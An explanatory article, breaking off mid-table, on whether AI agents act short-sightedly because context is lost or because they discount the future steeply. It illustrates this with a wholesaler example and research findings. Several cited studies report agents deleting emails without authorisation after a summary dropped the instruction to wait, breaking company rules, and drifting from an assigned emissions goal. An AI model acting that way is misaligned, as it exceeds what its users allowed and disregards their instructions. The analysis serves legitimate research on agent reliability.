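# Why AI agents act short-sightedly: lost context or steep discounting of the future

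## What are the two explanations for short-sighted behaviour in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can work on a task over many steps, such as searching files, sending messages, placing orders, and writing and testing code. Agents sometimes make choices that look good on the day and bad a month later. There are two main explanations. The agent may have lost context, meaning that the text that mentioned the later harm is no longer in its working context, so it lacks the information. Or it may discount the future steeply, meaning that it has the information but gives the harm little weight because it is far off. An agent can have both problems.

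### How a language-model agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines its own instructions and the user's request into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the server does not store the conversation between calls. Apart from the general knowledge stored in the model's weights during training, the agent has only the information in the prompt.

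Every model has a context window that limits how long the prompt can grow. Bolin defines it as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one call can use, including output. *Context windows*, Anthropic's developer documentation, lists windows of 200,000 tokens for some of the company's models and a million for others. An agent that reads documents can fill the smaller window in minutes. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, He (2026) had an agent read eight long reviews of research on ageing. By the fifth call, the prompt had reached 335,279 tokens, about 96% of which were file contents. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped at the fourth call.

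The software around the model, usually called the harness, has to handle the overflow. Its crudest method is truncation, which deletes the oldest part of the history. OpenAI's programming interface offers this as an option. According to the reference text quoted in a developer-forum thread, *Conversations API*, the "auto" setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation, while the default setting returns an error. In another thread, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a user reports that truncation happened at about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' limit. If this single report is right, a model can be working from much less text than its advertised window suggests.

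Compaction replaces the history with a shorter summary, usually written by a model. In He's demonstration, it reduced the eight reviews and the work done on them to 2,783 tokens. He then searched the summary for six details. The search found the three facts central to the task but not the three figures from appendix tables. I trust the misses more than the hits, because this was a single run and a search for strings as short as "18" and "60" can match by accident.

 

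Codex now compacts differently. Its interface returns an encrypted item in place of the old history. OpenAI describes this item in its documentation as opaque and not meant for people to read, so a developer cannot open it to check whether a particular warning survived.

The remaining tool is external memory, which means notes, files or databases that outlast the context window. What the agent writes there affects the model's output only after the agent loads it back into the prompt.

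### A choice, described without its cause

Short-sighted, or myopic, behaviour means choosing a nearer, smaller benefit over a later, larger one that the agent's stated goal favours. This definition covers only the agent's choices, but other writers also include the cause. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone call a learning agent myopic when it highly discounts the value of future reward. By their definition, an agent that chose the smaller benefit only because it had lost an email would not be myopic.

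Suppose an agent buys stock and fills orders for a small wholesaler, with instructions to maximise profit over the year. One morning it can save $100 by short-shipping a customer, which means sending fewer units than ordered. The customer will then cut its orders, which will cost the wholesaler $300 thirty days later. The agent's only source for this is an email it read three weeks ago, in which the customer warned of the consequences of another short delivery. The agent ships short, even though this loses $200 over the year and its stated goal therefore favours shipping in full.

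### The warning may be missing

A context window holds past text. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Understanding the context window*, describes it as the text a model can "look back on and reference". On the morning of the decision, the $300 loss has not happened yet, so no window of any size could contain it, but the window can contain the email from which the agent could expect the loss. A larger window lets an agent keep older text, which is not the same as looking further ahead.

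Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguish three things that are easily confused: the number of steps a task requires, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. Each can vary without the others. An agent with a short context window can work through a very long task if its harness summarises aggressively, and a system with an enormous window can still start every session with no information from earlier ones.

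A consequence "drops out" when the text that stated or implied it no longer informs the decision. The simplest case is deletion, where truncation removes the email or compaction produces a summary that omits the customer's threat. The email may also remain in storage but not return to the prompt. A reply in the *Conversations API* thread describes this arrangement, in which OpenAI's server stores every turn but the model receives only the part that fits its window. An agent's own notes can fail in the same way if nothing prompts the agent to open them.

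The hardest case to spot is an email that is still in the prompt but has no influence on the output. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect called context rot, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near its ends. Finding the email in a log of the prompt therefore proves only that the agent could have used it.

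With the warning gone, the agent compares a saving of $100 with no loss, so it ships short even if it values next month's dollar as much as today's. This assumes that, without the email, the agent expects no loss. Training may have given it a general idea that short deliveries annoy customers, and if it guessed from this that the loss would exceed $100, it could still decline to ship short.

### The loss may count for little

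Now suppose that the agent has the email and uses it. Whether it ships short depends on its discount function, the weight it gives to an outcome as a function of delay. Under exponential discounting, the standard form in reinforcement learning (training by reward), an outcome t days away has the weight

D(t) = γᵗ

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A γ of 0.95 per day removes 5% of the remaining weight with each day of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, a form common in research on human choice, the weight is

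D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

and a higher k means steeper discounting. Here the proportional loss of weight per day is large at first and shrinks as the delay grows.

The agent takes the saving when $100 today is worth more to it than the discounted $300. For the exponential agent, 300 × γ³⁰ must be less than 100, so γ must be below (1/3)^(1/30), or about 0.964. For the hyperbolic agent, 300 / (1 + 30k) must be less than 100, so k must be above 2/30, or about 0.067 per day.

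| Agent | Weight of the $300 loss today | Delay at which an outcome has half its weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | $222 | 69 days | Ships in full |
| Exponential, γ = 0.964 | about $100 | 19 days | Break-even |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | $64 | 14 days | Ships short |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | $231 | 100 days | Ships in full |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.067 | about $100 | 15 days | Break-even |
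| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | $75 | 10 days | Ships short |
| Warning lost, any γ or k | $0 | any | Ships short |

The half-weight column gives one measure of an agent's effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead the agent considers outcomes when making choices. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines it as the number of steps after which all later rewards together carry no more than half of the total weight. For exponential discounting, this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). A related measure, 1/(1 − γ), gives somewhat larger numbers. At γ = 0.95 the two are about 14 and 20 steps, and Hutter describes such an agent as planning no more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. His definition requires the weights to have a finite sum. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt) don't, so for the hyperbolic agent the table gives the delay at which a single outcome has lost half its weight, 1/k.

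An agent still gives some weight to losses beyond its effective horizon. At γ = 0.964 that horizon is 19 days, but a loss at 30 days counts for a third of its size. If the customer's orders had been worth $3,000, only an agent with γ below about 0.893 would have shipped short.

The two functions also differ at delays other than thirty days. At their break-even rates, both agents are indifferent about the shipment, but an outcome a year away keeps about 4% of its weight for the hyperbolic agent and less than two millionths for the exponential one. The hyperbolic agent can also change its mind as the decision approaches. With k = 0.1, thirty days before the decision, the saving is 30 days off and worth $25, while the loss is 60 days off and weighs about $43, so the agent plans to ship in full. On the day of the decision, the saving is worth $100 and the loss weighs $75, so it ships short. An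 exponential agent cannot reverse itself like this, because the extra thirty days multiply both sides by the same factor. Hutter notes that, in general, a discount function always measured from the agent's present leads to inconsistent plans unless it is exponential.

Any figure for γ also depends on the time step. An agent that makes 40 model calls a day and discounts by 0.99 per call has a daily factor of about 0.67, far below the break-even rate. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses γ and the step together. A deployed language model has no comparable setting, so researchers have to estimate any discount rate from its choices.

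### Two distances from one decision

Both explanations fit into one condition. The agent ships short when

100 > D(30) × L

where L is the loss it expects on the information it is using. Lost context lowers L, and steep discounting lowers D(30). (L can also be too low because the agent never works out where the shortcut leads, which is a limit on its lookahead.)

Two distances matter here, one looking back from the decision and one looking forward. The age of the information is how much text, or how many turns, separate the agent's reading of the email from the choice that needs it. The delay of the outcome is the thirty days between the choice and the loss. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) formalises this distinction for reinforcement learning. The policy memory length is the smallest number of recent observations and actions on which an agent's next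 action depends. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of future steps after which the best action has earned strictly more than any inferior one. For a wholesaler's agent that does not discount, the credit assignment length is about a month, because the short shipment has earned $100 more until the customer cuts its orders.

A task can require long memory but only short-term credit assignment, or the reverse. In the Passive T-Maze that Ni and colleagues built, the agent needs an observation from up to 1,500 steps back, but the credit assignment length is 1. Umbrella Length, an older test of up to 100 steps, has a memory length of 1 and a payoff that arrives only at the end. When they trained agents on both kinds of task, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, extended memory to the full 1,500 steps but did not improve long-term credit assignment.

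That result concerns small agents learning from reward, and credit assignment is not the same as patience. The definition of credit assignment length takes the discount factor γ as given. With γ at 0.95 per day, shipping short becomes the best action by the agent's own measure, even though the customer's orders still disappear on day thirty. Shipping short is then ahead from the first day, and the credit assignment length falls from a month to a single step.

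## How does losing context make an agent act short-sightedly?

If the customer's warning no longer affects the agent's decision and nothing else suggests a loss, the agent ships short whatever its discount rate. This can happen in four ways, and each looks different in the agent's trace, the log of prompts, outputs and tool calls that a developer can read afterwards.

### A sliding window deletes the warning

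Suppose the wholesaler's agent adds 10,000 tokens a day and the harness truncates the history to a sliding window of the latest 200,000. The email then stays in the prompt for twenty days. The agent ships in full on day 19 but ships short on day 21, even though the customer and prices are the same. The cause is easy to find in the trace, because the email's text appears in every prompt up to a certain call and in none after it, and the agent's reasoning on day 21 does not mention the threat.

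Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed a user's instruction in the first turn of histories of about 100,000 tokens and then kept only the five latest turns. Practically none of the instructions survived. With the same window, 17.5% of 126 constraints from real coding tasks survived, because some agents had restated them while working. An agent that repeats the customer's threat in its own later messages can likewise keep it in the prompt after the email has dropped out.

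### A summary leaves the warning out

Wang and colleagues also tested an agent in a simulated inbox. They asked the agent, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. The harness then summarised the history, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails.

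Summaries lose some kinds of text much more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 constraints that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In separate runs, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Each summary was based on the previous one, so later summaries could not recover a dropped rule.

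Their hypothesis is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. The customer's threat is easy to lose on that basis, since the agent can fill every order without it. Here the trace would show the email before the compaction and a summary that lists the customer's orders without the threat. (If the harness returns an encrypted summary, as Codex does, the developer can see only the first half of this.)

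Summarizing the context at a bad time makes the problem worse. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that had to combine four facts to identify a mushroom. After it had verified the facts, a scheduled summary erased them, and the agent guessed the wrong mushroom.

### What compaction costs in the middle of a task

For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They cut one successful run of each task at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had each of twelve recent models compress the history up to the cut to about a tenth of its size. A fixed agent then resumed from the same state of files and tools, with the original instruction, the compressed history and only as many further actions as the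 successful run had used.

The resumed runs completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with the worst summariser to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. Lost information probably does not explain the whole fall from 100%, because even an agent with its full history could sometimes exceed a budget copied from one successful run. Compressing the histories to a tenth of their length is also a severe target, and the coding histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, which no current harness would need to compact.

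Search and coding moved in opposite directions as the cut came later:

| Point of the cut | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files kept but no history | Coding, original files and no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly in the files it has edited. At the latest cut, those files alone were enough to complete 71.9% of the tasks. A search agent's findings are mostly in its history, so a later cut puts more of them at risk. The wholesaler's agent has both kinds of information. Its order book is in a database and survives any compaction, but it learned of the threat from one email that it has no particular reason to reopen.

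Among the failed runs, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary had left out something critical. A summary had turned a guess into a conclusion in 56.7% of the runs that stopped too early, compared with 46.0% of those that used up their actions. For the wholesaler, such a summary might read "customer complained about a short delivery, resolved". A search of the prompt would then find the customer's name, but the summary would give the agent a reason to expect no loss.

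None of these tasks involves a trade-off between a small early gain and a larger later loss, so CompAct-Bench is good evidence that summaries drop what an agent later needs, but not of how often this leads to a short-sighted choice. An agent can also lose context without a clear drop in its completion score. Salle and colleagues found that the scores of two models with million-token windows barely changed whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The agents could recover most of what they needed from their files, even though the rules against cheating disappeared from the summaries.

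### The warning sits in notes that the agent does not reopen

Suppose the agent copies the threat into a file of customer notes on the day it reads the email. Three weeks later it checks the stock list and the order book, finds nothing about the threat in either, and ships less than the customer ordered. The trace would contain a call that writes the note, but no call that reads it after the email drops out of the agent's context and before the agent decides what to ship.

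Salle and colleagues tested a fuller version of such notes. Before each compaction, their harness saved the entire history to a file, and the summary gave the file's location. This did not beat ordinary summaries on any of the three benchmarks. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. These results could mean that the agents seldom opened the file, or that they opened it and gained little.

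Something has to prompt an agent to look for evidence that has left its context. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a prompt inside the model. Another language model marked the points in 2,521 agent runs at which the agent needed evidence no longer in its context. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Qwen3.5-9B just before each action. Given one point where the agent needed old evidence and one where it did not, the classifier scored the first higher 76.5% of the time. A classifier given only outward signs, such as context length and turn count, managed about 55%. So a model may carry a usable signal that something is missing even when neither the model nor the harness acts on that signal. The finding is a correlation, and it rests on a language model's labels. An order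 form that never mentions the threat may also give the model little to build such a signal from.

### The warning is in the window but has little effect

A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which divides a fixed total among them. If the relevant text has the score s\* and the other tokens have the scores sⱼ, the share of the relevant text is

a\* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

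If a thousand unrelated tokens each score 10 lower than the relevant text, the relevant text still gets about 96% of the attention. Its share falls to a third when it competes with two other passages that have the same score.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether models behave this way. Five small open models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed at or above 0.96. When the filler was similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same item, its accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Across all five models, the attention left on the correct statement explained 35 to 58% of the variation in error, while the length of the text explained at most 8%. If this carries over to the wholesaler, three weeks of stock lists would do little harm to the agent's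 recall of the warning, but several later emails in which the same customer sets out different delivery terms could harm it a lot.

Liu's result contradicts an earlier claim that input length alone lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as inputs grew, even when all the relevant information was still there. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on compaction, reports that the fall ranged from 13.9 to 85%. According to Liu, accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens when Du and colleagues hid the extra tokens from the model but kept their positions. Liu reproduced a fall of this kind on exam questions. In the retrieval task, however, hiding 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same tokens visible didn't lower it at all, so hiding tokens seems to reduce accuracy in itself.

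Liu's retrieval tests used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and evidence from other models is mixed. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), padding lengthened GPT-5.5's puzzle prompts from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, and accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, which is within noise. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a much larger decline for Jev, a model with a restricted set of outputs, from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. But the longer inputs were different problems and may have been harder. In a separate test, Jev and two other models used evidence least when it was in the middle of the text.

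Agents may be especially likely to stop following warnings, because obeying one leaves no example in the conversation for them to follow later. A required phrase, by contrast, appears in each reply and so serves as an example for the next one. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, while it kept performing required actions 100% of the time.

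The trace helps least when context is lost this way. It would show the email in the prompt for the decision, followed by reasoning that ignores or misreports it.

### Goal drift with the goal still in the prompt

An agent's own past actions can also compete with its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of the context, told the agent to minimise the portfolio's emissions, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a target and then return to minimising emissions. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, or roughly 3,000 to 91,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the ten steps after it.

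Two scores measured drift from 0 to 1, relative to a baseline run without a profit phase. The first covered purchases, so if the baseline agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the score was 0.2. The second measured how much more of the tested agent's portfolio was still in high-emission stocks at the end than the baseline agent's. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, but after 64 steps, with emails and news stories also pushing for profit, it scored 0.72 for stocks it had failed to sell.

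Deletion cannot explain the drift, because the goal never left the prompt. Arike and colleagues tested whether the goal's distance back in the context could explain it. They replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies, though most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. In a third test, they emptied the history but left the portfolio as it was, and the upward trend vanished. The agents seem to have copied their earlier behaviour, so in this case extra context caused the error and deleting it helped.

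Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, which held to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps under pressure. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. Some models named the correct goal but still kept the wrong stocks, so an agent that can repeat a warning on request will not necessarily act on it.

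### What the lost-context account predicts

The account makes firm predictions when the warning is missing from the prompt, and weaker ones when the warning is there but poorly used.

| Change to the wholesaler's case | Warning missing from the prompt | Warning present but poorly used |
|---|---|---|
| More text between the email and the decision | Errors begin once the email has gone | Errors rise if the new text competes with the email |
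| Loss arrives after 1 day instead of 30 | No effect | No effect |
| Agent passes a window or summary boundary | Errors appear abruptly | No jump unless the boundary removes the email or its rivals |
| Harness restates the warning before the decision | Errors stop | Errors fall, perhaps not to zero |
| Loss grows from $300 to $3,000 | No effect | Errors may fall |

Restating the lost fact has the most direct support. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents company rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in a history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 but didn't eliminate them. In one session that Wang,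 Zhang and colleagues describe, the summary had also misstated the task as deleting spam, and an agent could still follow an error like that after the instruction is restated.

Averaging over many runs can hide the abrupt onset. A sliding window removes the email's warning at a predictable moment, but any summary can drop it, and different runs lose it at different summaries. The average error can then rise smoothly even though the error in each run jumps suddenly. To see the jump, a researcher has to align the runs at the summary that dropped the warning.

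The prediction about size holds only if the agent cannot see the change. An email from a customer who threatens a $3,000 loss, for example, may stay in the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that, with one summariser, labelling a constraint as important raised the rate at which it survived from 9.1% to 22.0%.

If the email is present but the agent uses it poorly, the effect of the loss's size depends on whether the agent underweights the loss or sometimes overlooks the email. Suppose the agent counts the loss at a fraction w of its true size. With a $300 loss, it ships short when 100 > 300w, so when w is below one third. With a $3,000 loss, it ships short only when w is below one thirtieth, so a larger loss can change its choice, just as it can for an agent that discounts the future. But if the agent overlooks the email completely in some runs and uses it fully in the others, the size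 of the loss makes no difference.

### When losing the text does not mean losing foresight

Deleting context sometimes improves an agent's results. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models on long searches. As failed attempts piled up in the history, the agents tended to give up or offer doubtful answers long before the context window was full. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7 answered 65.6% of questions correctly when it kept its whole history and 80.2% when the harness discarded all but the latest tool results.

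An agent may also be able to work out the consequence again. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction. In Chen's study, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as writing emails only in English, but by 6 points for norms that models tend to follow unprompted, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Norms differ from forecasts, such as the prediction of a lost sale, but training can supply either when the prompt has lost it.

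From general knowledge, the wholesaler's agent might estimate a one in two chance of losing $300 of business. It would then expect to lose $150 and, if it doesn't discount the future, ship in full. If it estimated one in four, it would expect to lose $75 and ship short. It can't work out from general knowledge that this customer has already threatened to cut its orders. A short shipment after the email has dropped out of context is therefore the strongest evidence of lost context when the loss depended on a fact about the customer that the agent could not have guessed.

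## Where would a steep discount rate come from, and do language models have one?

If the second explanation is right, the wholesaler's agent uses the customer's email but discounts the $300 loss to less than $100. This requires a γ below about 0.964 per day or a k above about 0.067. Nobody sets either value for a deployed language model, so anyone who offers this explanation has to show where the discount rate would come from and find signs of it in the model's choices.

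### A planner whose discount rate is known

The cause of short-sighted behavior is certain for one simple agent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a relative of AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent. This relative started with a correct model of its world and planned by searching through possible futures. On each step it could take a reward of 4 or pass, and six passes in a row earned 1,000. It could always see the whole state of its world, so it had nothing to forget.

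The researchers raised γ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 0.4 or below, the agent took the small reward on every step and collected 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 or above, it always waited for the reward of 1,000 and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered, probably because the two policies were close in value and the search was slightly inaccurate. With γ at 0.4, a reward six steps away keeps about 0.4% of its weight, so the 1,000 counts for about 4, and the agent can get 4 immediately and another 4 on the next step. With γ at 0.6, the 1,000 counts for about 47.

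A hyperbolic version showed the reversal described earlier for the wholesaler's agent. With a k of 1.8 per step, at every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then wait for the large one, but it never started waiting.

Lamont and colleagues also had to give the planner enough lookahead. They note that it must search at least seven steps ahead to find the large reward. A planner that searched only five steps would have taken the 4 every time, even with γ at 1. The low γ is a safe explanation here only because the experimenters controlled both γ and the search depth.

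### γ in the training of language-model agents

Developers train agents with reinforcement learning by letting them attempt a task many times and making the actions in the better attempts more likely. *SLEA-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, applies exponential discounting to the common case of a single reward R for success or failure at the last step, T. The return credited to an action at step t is then

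γ^(T−t) × R

With γ at 0.95, an action thirty steps before the end receives 21% of the reward. This apparently steep discounting does not teach an agent to take small early gains, because the reward contains none. Two actions that lead to success at the same step receive the same credit. But a γ below 1 favours success in twenty steps over success in fifty, so it could teach an agent to hurry.

Many recent training methods reward the attempt as a whole, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). *PGPO* (2026) addresses tasks in which feedback arrives only after the attempt is over, and it allows any discount factor γ up to and including 1, where 1 means no discounting. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a method in which the trainer runs several attempts at the same task, scores each at its end, and gives every turn and token in an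 attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt compared with the others. The first turn gets as much credit as the last, which amounts to a γ of 1 within the attempt.

Some evidence suggests that equal credit also works better. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a program checked the final state of a database, a file system or a similar record. Spreading the resulting credit evenly over the turns beat rules of thumb that concentrated it where progress seemed to happen. In 98% of real runs, measurable progress changed on a single turn, when the agent wrote its results at the end. Credit based on progress would therefore have gone only to that turn and not to the early decisions.

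Discounting has more room to do harm when an agent is also rewarded along the way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes several methods that score individual turns, often with another language model as the judge. It also describes AgentPRM, which learns an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each state. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

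r + γ × V(next state)

where r is the reward just received. Suppose a judge rewards the wholesaler's agent for each saving on the turn when it occurs. At the earlier example's 40 calls a day and γ of 0.99 per call, the loss of the customer comes 1,200 calls later and keeps about six millionths of its weight. Training on these rewards would teach the agent to ship short.

Even without discounting, when an agent gets only one reward, at the end of a task, it is hard for it to learn which action caused the result, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* notes that this gets harder as tasks grow longer. An agent may therefore never learn that short deliveries drive customers away, in which case it would be underestimating the loss rather than discounting it.

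### Rewards that stop when the episode ends

Training attempts, or episodes, have to end, and nothing that happens afterwards can affect the reward. If the wholesaler's agent had trained in a simulation that ended twenty days after each shipment, the $300 loss would never have entered its score, and shipping short would have earned $100 more every time. Rewards up to day 20 would effectively have a weight of 1 and later rewards a weight of 0, whereas exponential and hyperbolic discounting reduce the weight gradually. Setting γ to 1 would not help, because γ applies only to rewards received before the episode ends.

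The check at the end can also miss a delayed loss because it runs before the loss happens. A program that inspects the order book on the last day finds the filled orders and the saved $100, but it can't detect the orders that will be lost next month.

The shortest episode is a single reply. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the standard methods for training on single replies assume that rewards follow directly from individual actions, whereas in multi-turn tasks the outcome appears only after a long exchange. A model trained only on single replies was never rewarded for what a reply led to five turns later. This can make the model act short-sightedly in a month-long task, but whether it does depends on how the model generalises.

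### Why next-token prediction is not a discount rate

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. It is tempting to conclude that it looks only one token ahead and so has a γ near zero. The training objective, which the model minimises, is

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of a text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Every token has the same weight, regardless of its position. More importantly, the objective contains no outcomes for the model to trade off, so there is nothing to discount. The text already exists, and the model's predictions can't change what comes later in it.

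Predicting the next token can also require looking far ahead in the events the text describes. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a model benefits from working out what the opponent will do several moves later. Training even favours some preparation for later tokens, because the computation at one token feeds into the predictions for those that follow. The same objective trains a model to continue stories about both a careful investor and a gambler, who have very different discount rates.

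### Impatience copied from people or requested in the prompt

A model trained to predict text can still learn a discount rate that is present in the text. People often prefer money now to more money later, and they write about it. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and an immediate sum that fell from 20 cents to 13. When asked how it chose, the model said it had used "a model of common human decision-making". It also recognised the experiment as a test of discount rates and cited research on hyperbolic discounting. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answers, but this reply does show that the model could recognise the test.

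Giving a model a character to play is a better test of imitation. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, told two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to answer either as a 35-year-old with a stable job or as a person in treatment for heroin addiction. When the models gave one-word answers, the patient role raised the estimated discount rate by a factor of about 1.6 in both. In the human study the role came from, the patients' rate was about twice that of the controls. But when the larger model wrote out its reasoning before answering as the patient, it chose to wait on 22 of 27 questions and wrote that patience would support recovery. It seems to have imitated what people write about recovering from addiction, which need not match what patients choose.

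The prompt can also set the horizon directly. One investment prompt in the same paper offered $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the paper's main subject, took the $500,000. When the prompt included one more sentence telling it to choose the greatest benefit within eight months, it took the $20,000. If the wholesaler's instructions mention a weekly savings target as well as profit for the year, the agent may ship short because it is following the nearer target. The prompt is the easiest source to check because the developer can read it.

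### What early tests of language models found

Researchers usually measure a model's discount rate by having it choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later, such as $50 today or $80 in two months. They vary the sums and delays to find the point at which the model switches from one option to the other, then calculate the rate from that point.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both less patient than people when researchers questioned them in 2023. GPT-3.5 favoured the earlier payment whatever the amounts, so no discount rate could describe its choices. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to choose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years. They checked that each model preferred some money to none and valued a payment less as its delay grew. Only three passed both checks, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three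 discounted more steeply than people.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the shape of the discount curve by having models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. The researchers conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone does not support this, since a hyperbolic curve can be very steep. With k at 0.1 per day, an outcome a month away loses three quarters of its weight. The main analysis also excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so it cannot show how many models have a discount function.

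Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this on open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They varied the delay and the premium (the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one) and estimated how likely each model was to wait. An agent that discounts the future needs a larger premium for a longer delay. Most of the models did not show this pattern, though Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. Qwen3-4B, even when it reasoned before answering, needed a smaller premium for a longer delay, which no discount function allows. For most of these models, a fitted k would therefore not describe an actual discount function.

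### The 2026 measurements of discount rates

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models, a Gemini model and a Claude model a questionnaire that psychologists use on people, with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. From the answers, they estimated k in the hyperbolic formula, as a rate per day. The estimates were 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three models. The human controls had a k of about 0.013, roughly five to eight times as high.

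The researchers then searched for each switching point in the two Qwen3 models. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and changed the later sum, up to twenty times the immediate one, until the answer flipped. This search produced far higher discount rates. The table converts them into the wholesaler's terms, using 300 / (1 + 30k).

| Who, and how measured | k per day | Weight of the $300 loss today | Choice |
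|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $286 | Ships in full |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $279 | Ships in full |
| Human controls, questionnaire | 0.013 | $216 | Ships in full |
| Heroin patients, questionnaire | 0.025 | $171 | Ships in full |
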